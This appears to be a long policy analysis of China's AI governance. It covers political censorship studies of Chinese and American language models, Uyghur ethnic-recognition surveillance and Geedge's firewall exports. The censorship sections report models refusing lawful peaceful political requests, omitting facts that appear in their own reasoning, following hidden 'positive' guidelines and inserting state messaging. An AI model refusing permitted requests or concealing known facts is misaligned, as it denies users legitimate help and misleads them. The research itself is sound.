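But the second question bank shows that the authorities also want models to talk about China's political system in an acceptable way. The 2024 version told companies to screen what users typed in order to "guide the model to generate positive" content.

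The limit on over-refusal has a weakness because the companies control the question banks. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Bratislava, points out that a model can refuse many harmless questions close to a sensitive subject and still stay under the 5% ceiling if the company leaves such questions out of its bank.

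### Refusals and false answers

The best-known academic test is thorough, but the models it covered are now old. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When questioned in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

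Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, within the American range. Pan and Xu accept that some false answers may come from ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge.

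The study also tested whether the Chinese models refused more often because they were weaker or more cautious in general. The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions about China, so general caution cannot explain most of the original gap.

A newer experiment isolates the effect of the subject better. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each in three versions. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place, and only the city names and the word for the government changed. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The American ones were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The refusal rates in English were:

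| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the requests supported the government. Averaged over the three settings, they refused 23.6% of requests that only expressed a pro-government opinion and 53.7% of requests to organise people behind one. For anti-government requests, the figures were 41.7% and 65.7%. This resembles what Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found on Chinese social media in 2013, when censors tolerated a lot of criticism but removed posts that could bring crowds together. The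 models are less selective than those censors, since they also refused over 40% of requests that only criticised the government.

But the models can distinguish plain criticism from attempts to mobilise people. When asked to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three models that never refused to classify them correctly labelled 95% of the plain criticism as not mobilising anyone.

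Liu and colleagues also expected Chinese models to be especially strict about political requests compared with other harmful ones, but the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when they excluded two American models. Although their evidence on how Chinese models treat China is strong, they have only weak evidence on whether those models are stricter about politics in general.

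The restrictions also cover images. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) tested models with 200 politically sensitive images and found censorship both in the Chinese models and in the services built around them.

### Official positions in ordinary answers

Users can tell that something is missing when a model refuses to answer, but this is much harder to notice when the model answers fluently and repeats the government's position.

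CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI is hardly neutral; its announcement quoted the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But its next evaluation, in December 2025, gave less support to Washington's warnings. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and only 7% in English, with minimal agreement in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI called the model "relatively uncensored" in the three languages other than Chinese.

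Foreigners who use Chinese models in English can be affected too. CEIAS found that the models sometimes write about China when asked about other places. In April 2026 its researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories, on subjects from cuisine to political opposition. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence on the question and then moved on to China's peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". Excluding Taiwan, about one answer in ten had a substantial amount of China-related content in place of what the user had asked for.

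Such answers depended more on the subject than on the country. On the ten most affected topics, they made up 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin. Kimi gave them 41% of the time in English and 83% in Mandarin, and Zhipu's GLM-5 8% and 62%, while Alibaba's Qwen stayed at about 14% in both languages. Taiwan was a special case, as even a question about its food led Qwen to state that the island is an inalienable part of China.

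These figures are less reliable than those of Liu and colleagues. CEIAS asked each question only once and used an AI model, Claude, to score the answers. CEIAS also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. The Mandarin result fits CAISI's finding on language, but the exact percentages could easily change with another host.

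### American models show some of the same behaviour

Chinese law does not appear to be the only cause, because American models also treated China differently from other countries in Liu and colleagues' experiment. They refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of those set elsewhere.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found something similar for other repressive states. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek in March 2026 by asking them in English for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which punish criticism of the authorities, and 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

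DeepSeek's V3 model fell within the range of the American models, refusing 35% of requests about the restrictive group and 7% about the permissive one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% and 16%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%. Llama refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi, once on the ground that such material could be illegal in China. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about either group, which shows that an American developer can avoid the problem.

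The Board could not determine the cause. Its results for Taiwan make it unlikely that the models had only learned each country's speech laws. Taiwanese law allows criticism of the authorities, but Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests for it, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive countries. The model may have treated anything about Taiwan as sensitive.

A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues offers training on Chinese state media as one explanation for models' slanted answers. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, the researchers found more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset for training models. After they further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 state-scripted news items, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons.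 After 64,000 items, the model described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they put the same political questions to them in two languages. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 84% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. No Chinese regulator approved either model, but Beijing's control of its own press seems to have been enough to influence their answers, whether or not anyone in the government planned it.

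### Law, training data and intent

The tests measure different behaviours, which probably have different causes. State media in the training data is a good explanation for answers that lean towards Beijing, especially in Chinese. It explains the refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment less well, because the requests needed hardly any knowledge of China.

There is also evidence that the models leave out facts they have learned. CEIAS cites a 2025 paper by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, who found sensitive facts in DeepSeek's internal reasoning that its final answers omitted or reworded. CEIAS also describes a China Media Project investigation into Qwen3. For questions about China, the model produced guidelines such as "Keep the answer positive and constructive". For questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the guideline was to be neutral and objective. A model's account of its own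 rules isn't always reliable, but this one closely matches the 2024 standard.

In Liu and colleagues' test, moving a request from a foreign democracy to China raised refusals by 62 points in the Chinese models and by 23 points in the American ones. If the causes at work in the American models have the same effect in the Chinese models, about 39 points remain that Chinese law and company policy might explain. This is a rough estimate, because the two groups differ in many ways besides the law, and the researchers do not claim to have identified a cause.

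The release dates suggest the same thing. Of the four Chinese models Pan and Xu tested, ChatGLM had by far the lowest refusal rate and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. Pan and Xu warn against making much of the timing, since ChatGLM also came out of a university.

The law is therefore most likely the main reason for the extra refusals about China, though companies go further than it requires. The standard does not require a model to refuse help with a peaceful rally in support of the government. But companies have a strong incentive to be overcautious, because a single embarrassing answer could get them into trouble with the CAC, while needless refusals do them little harm.

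China's regulations make clear that the state intends to control political content at home, but none of the tests shows an intention to influence foreigners. When a Chinese model repeats official policy in an answer about Australia, the simplest explanation is that its developers trained it to be careful with words like "sovereignty" and "human rights" but not to check which country the user meant.

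### Models that leave China

Unintended restrictions can still affect people abroad. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. The download includes any restrictions learned in training, though not the filters on a company's own servers. CEIAS cites a study, *R1dacted*, that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 even when the researchers ran it on their own machines.

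Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, built its Sunflower models for 31 Ugandan languages on Alibaba's Qwen. Few Western companies would have made such a product, which gives some support to China's claim to share technology. If Sunflower behaves like the model it came from, CEIAS's results for a later version of Qwen suggest that users might notice nothing odd until they asked about Taiwan. But derived models often behave differently from the originals. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that its version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 99.3% of a set of questions on subjects that the original blocked. The restrictions in an exported model therefore depend partly on who adapts it, so each derived model needs to be tested separately.

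### The commitments on opinion and host-country law

If China's promise not to manipulate public opinion applies at home, there is strong evidence that China is breaking it there. An open refusal is censorship but hardly manipulation, because the user knows that the model has declined. "Manipulation" better describes the official preference for "positive" answers, and answers that leave out facts the model has already produced in its reasoning. Chinese users are the least likely to learn that a model has left something out. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, with heavy qualifications or a referral to official channels, but only 2% in English.

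The case is much weaker abroad. The 2023 Initiative opposes using AI for the purpose of manipulating opinion, and the tests show a side effect rather than a purpose. This defence would be weaker if Beijing knew about the side effect and kept promoting the models without asking companies to fix it.

The tests are a poor measure of whether the promise to obey host countries' laws is being kept, because few countries have a law that a slanted answer about Taiwan would break. The conflict with privacy law is clearer. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company said it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law.

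## Surveillance, ethnic recognition and exports

The non-discrimination clause is the easiest of China's commitments to test, because several Chinese companies have built software that identifies people by ethnicity. Ordinary face recognition turns a face into numbers and compares them with those from photographs on file. Ethnic-recognition AI adds a classifier, trained on labelled faces, that guesses whether the person belongs to a particular group. In China that group is usually the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people whose homeland is Xinjiang in the north-west. Police can then search footage for everyone the software classifies as Uyghur, or receive an alert when such a person walks past, even if that person is on no watch list.

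### Evidence of Uyghur alarms

The best-known evidence appeared in *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) by IPVM, an American video surveillance research firm. IPVM found a confidential test report from January 2018 on Huawei's website. Huawei had tested face-recognition software from Megvii, another Chinese company, on its servers, cameras and cloud platform. The report listed "Uyghur alert" among the basic functions that had passed the test. Huawei deleted the document soon after IPVM asked about it.

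Huawei told IPVM that this was "simply a test" with no real-world application, and later that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. It therefore accepts that the test took place, but has not explained why anyone checked for a Uyghur alarm if no customer wanted one. Megvii said its products were not designed to label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record.

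Researchers have found many test reports and police tenders for ethnic recognition software. The test reports show that the software existed and worked at least once, and the tenders show that police wanted it, but neither proves that police received or used it. Healy (2021), an IPVM researcher, told the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, that tenders specifically requiring Uyghur face detection were "commonplace". After Dahua, a large camera maker, denied selling an ethnicity-focused function, IPVM and the Los Angeles Times found that its systems had sent "real-time Uyghur Warnings" to Chinese police, according to Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*.

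The state also helped make ethnicity a routine category, so it is hard to blame the software on a few companies acting alone. A 2017 public-security standard for video surveillance, which Dahua, Hikvision and Uniview helped write, includes an ethnicity identifier, according to Biometric Update's *China’s controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*.

Hikvision, the largest camera maker, in which the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group holds a controlling share, has issued the most denials and been contradicted the most often. It says a software update removed minority recognition from its products years ago. But a $6 million contract from December 2022, for a county on the island of Hainan, specified Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection as part of the "Standard Configuration", according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking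 surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). The outlet later clarified that the county had not awarded the contract to Hikvision directly. On 24 October 2023, six days after Xi announced the Initiative, Rollet and Kashga (2023), in *China*, reported that a live guide to Hikvision's latest software still listed the attribute "are they an ethnic minority". Hikvision deleted it when IPVM asked for comment.

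Weeks later IPVM asked about a Hikvision project at Minjiang University, a state university in Fujian province, whose tender had included "fasting month" alerts for ethnic minority students. In its *Partner Letter* (2023), Hikvision confirmed that a subsidiary was the general contractor, but said that the subsidiary and the university had dropped the alerts because they conflicted with human rights principles, and that no Hikvision product recognises ethnicity. Even if this is true, the university had asked for software to find students keeping Ramadan. Louisa Greve of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, quoted in IPVM's *Hikvision Wins Project Requiring Ramadan Alerts Against Minorities* (2023), asked "why in the world does it even consider doing business" with such a customer.

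The most recent police documents date from 2023. The German outlet Table.Media obtained five tenders from Shanghai, Chengdu and Zhejiang province, all for systems that would identify Uyghurs and issue an alert, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Police in Shanghai's Xuhui district wanted to use 3,700 cameras to find out where Uyghurs were and whom they met. The software was not meant to single out any of China's other officially recognised ethnic groups, so it is difficult to describe as a neutral demographic tool.

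Haiyuer Kuerban of the World Uyghur Congress told Table.Media that the government regards Uyghurs "as a foreign body separate from the majority Han ethnic group". Rushan Abbas of the Campaign for Uyghurs told The China Project that the technology "undermines the core principles of human rights". Zuhre, a Uyghur exile in Turkey, described being afraid to visit friends in case the cameras around their flats set off an alarm.

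Most of this evidence predates the Initiative, so it is a better guide to what China was doing when it made the promise than to what it has done since. No public record shows that the police have withdrawn the software. Newer systems may also leave less evidence of ethnic targeting. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, a summary of a 2026 Financial Times investigation, describes cameras with built-in language models that let officers search footage by typing a description, such as a woman in a red hat. Nothing in the summary concerns ethnicity, but an officer could type "man with a beard and a prayer cap", and no tender or software manual would need to mention Uyghurs.

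### From Xinjiang to the courts

In Xinjiang, software has helped the police decide whom to detain. The region's Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officers' reports, and flags people it rates as suspicious. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app in 2019 and found that officers were recording behaviour such as unusual electricity use and avoidance of the front door. According to an official bulletin that journalists published the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps. *The party's AI*, an ASPI report (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), reports that early versions of the platform misclassified some people, but police had orders to follow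 it without question.

In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. The office described surveillance there as "highly invasive" and "likely to be discriminatory", as quoted by IPVM.

ASPI also found newer projects aimed at minorities. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. One of its aims is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would analyse posts, pictures and videos in those languages and give early warnings. The laboratory says the work is needed to protect "national stability and ethnic unity", which suggests that it sees minority speech as a special risk, although a defender could say the project only extends to minorities the monitoring that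 Mandarin speakers already live with.

Elsewhere in the justice system, AI affects everyone and the main concern is fairness. Shanghai's "206 System", which the company iFlyTek built, checks evidence and advises on arrests and suspended sentences. Two academics with inside access found that it drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the result but not the data, the model or its accuracy. In a related Shanghai system, prosecutors must explain their decision and get approval if they want to drop a case that the model recommends pursuing, or to seek probation where it recommends prison. Both examples that Ryan and colleagues quote involve more leniency than the model recommended.

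Using AI to check that evidence is complete could protect innocent people. Brazilian courts use more than 140 AI programs, but unlike Chinese courts, they are independent of the ruling party. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. A prison AI system in Guangzhou flags inmates who look angry during roll-call so that a psychologist can step in. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, so some of these systems may work much less well than advertised.

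*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese procurement contracts with records of local unrest. Unrest led local authorities to buy more face-recognition AI, and these purchases reduced later unrest. This suggests that the technology was bought partly to control protest, since protests should have made little difference to police purchases meant only for fighting ordinary crime.

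### Beijing's reply and the law it cites

Chinese officials reject this account and say they were fighting terrorism. In March 2014 assailants with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station, and two months later bombers killed 39 at a market in Urumqi. Officials describe the camps as vocational training centres and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. The foreign ministry called IPVM's Huawei story "purely slander". In the statement that IPVM reproduces, the ministry said China used facial recognition no more widely than Western countries do and did not target any ethnic group.

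Terrorism explains why the state wanted more surveillance in Xinjiang, but not why an alarm in Shanghai goes off because someone looks Uyghur. Ethnicity is almost no evidence that any one person among 12 million is planning an attack. The Initiative's non-discrimination clause also has no exception for security.

Officials also point to Chinese privacy law, which does restrain companies. In 2021 a Hangzhou court ordered a safari park to delete the face data of Guo Bing, a law lecturer who had refused to have his face scanned to get in. The Personal Information Protection Law took effect that November and classes biometric data as sensitive. Measures on facial recognition, in force since 1 June 2025, generally stop businesses from making a face scan the only way to verify identity. They also ban facial recognition equipment in places such as hotel rooms and public toilets, and require organisations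 that hold face data on 100,000 or more people to register with the authorities.

These rules do much less to restrain the police. Article 13 of the privacy law lets state bodies process personal data without consent when their legal duties require it. Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places if they are necessary for "public security", the reason police give for watching Uyghurs. The 2025 measures require notice except where other laws waive it. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, helped write the measures.

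The drafting history is more revealing than the exemptions. The first draft of the privacy law, in 2020, listed race and ethnicity as sensitive information. The final version replaced them with the vaguer "specific identity". The 2023 draft of the facial-recognition measures would have banned using the technology to analyse a person's race, ethnicity or religion, except with consent, in emergencies, or for national or public security. The final version omits this ban, and the regulators never explained why. The security exception would have covered most police work, but the ban would still have applied to private companies, and China chose not to adopt it.

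### What Geedge sold

China also sells surveillance technology abroad, much of it through the Digital Silk Road, the part of the Belt and Road programme that covers digital exports. The most detailed evidence comes from more than 100,000 documents leaked from Geedge Networks. Fang Binxing, known as the father of the "Great Firewall" that blocks foreign websites in China, co-founded the company in 2018.

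Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, sits inside telecom companies' networks and inspects their traffic. It can block websites and recognise the tools people use to get around blocking, such as virtual private networks (VPNs). OSnews quotes a list of capabilities from the digital forensics group InterSecLab, including tracking phones in real time, giving internet users reputation scores and infecting their devices with malware. Much of this is network engineering rather than AI, so the leak is better evidence about China's digital exports in general than about its AI exports.

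InterSecLab identified the foreign customers as the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, plus one unidentified country. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all four named countries among the original signatories of the WAICO treaty. Nothing suggests that buying a firewall led any of them to sign. But WAICO's tasks include matching suppliers with buyers, and its restriction to civilian AI would not obviously exclude police systems.

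In Myanmar, the customer was the military junta that overthrew an elected government in 2021. Activists from Justice For Myanmar found the gateway in 26 data centres, where it could monitor about 33.4 million users, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar*. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) reports that the gateway has helped the junta enforce a ban on VPNs. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) found no direct evidence so far that the junta had used it to target individual activists.

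The leak is very probably genuine. Reporters and technical experts spent almost a year on the documents before publishing, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Forging 572 gibibytes of source code, support tickets and internal records would also be extremely difficult.

An academic check gave more mixed results. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) extracted 6.9 million working web addresses from the files and tested whether networks in four countries blocked them. In China, 3.2% of the leaked addresses were blocked, compared with 0.8% of the world's million most popular sites, so the files are clearly related to Chinese censorship. In Pakistan the figures were 1.6% and 1.9%, so the test cannot show that Geedge's equipment was doing the blocking there. The researchers had no access to networks in Kazakhstan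 or Ethiopia, so the evidence that Geedge worked in those countries comes mainly from its own records.

### Who wants these systems?

The trade figures partly support the view that Beijing is deliberately spreading its political system through such sales. Beraja and his co-authors collected 1,636 deals in facial-recognition AI from 2008 to 2021, between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had 238 of them, more than the United States' 211 but only about 15% of the total, according to the economists' summary on interest.co.nz. The data leave out the value of each deal and stop before the recent boom in AI.

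*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, especially after unrest at home. American exports showed no such pattern. The timing suggests that demand from worried governments drives these purchases, since Beijing does not decide when protests break out in other countries. But demand cannot be the whole explanation, or the same governments would also have bought more from American companies. Chinese firms may be cheaper or less worried about their reputation, and neither explanation requires orders from Beijing.

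A company's sale of surveillance technology proves little about its government's intentions. Sales to Pakistan by Canadian and German companies, for example, are not generally taken as evidence that Canada and Germany wanted to make the country more authoritarian. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces the first version of the country's firewall to Sandvine, a Canadian company. When Sandvine left in 2023, the Chinese company Geedge replaced it, using hardware and software from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France. Thales said that it had nothing to do with the surveillance function of Geedge's product, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). A separate system, which lets Pakistan's army and intelligence service tap phones, came from the German company Utimaco through an Emirati firm.

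American companies also helped build surveillance inside China. The Uyghur alarm that Huawei tested ran on NVIDIA chips. In September 2025 the Associated Press traced the software behind the Xinjiang policing platform to a Chinese company that had earlier sold IBM's police-analysis software.

Still, the Chinese state is closer to Geedge than Canada was to Sandvine. Geedge shares research and code with a laboratory of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The United States put Sandvine on a sanctions list in February 2024 and removed it only after the company had left dozens of countries. The Chinese government can stop exports too, as it showed in 2020 by restricting sales of recommendation algorithms during the TikTok dispute. Tong and Cai found no explicit state directives in the leak. The evidence therefore better supports the charge that the government knowingly tolerates Geedge's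 exports than the charge that it centrally plans them.

### Selling what a government orders

A company that installs a firewall because the host government ordered one is mostly keeping China's promise to obey local law. Geedge even lets its customers choose what to block.

The Initiative's promise to "ensure personal privacy" is harder to reconcile with the sales, because it is not subject to local law. In Pakistan, the sales may be hard to defend even under local law, since Amnesty International found that the authorities often ignored the country's own warrant requirements.

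The sovereignty defence also has a weakness on China's own terms. Geedge updates its customers' systems remotely from China and pools information about VPNs from all of them, so a VPN discovered in one country can quickly be blocked in another. A government that buys such a system gains control over its citizens but becomes dependent on a foreign supplier. The minority-language laboratory in Beijing conflicts more directly with the sovereignty defence, because it also aims to analyse public opinion in Belt and Road countries. If it monitored Uyghur speakers in Kazakhstan without the Kazakh government's consent, China would be violating the sovereignty it asks others to respect. So far, ASPI has documented the laboratory's aim but has not documented a working system abroad.
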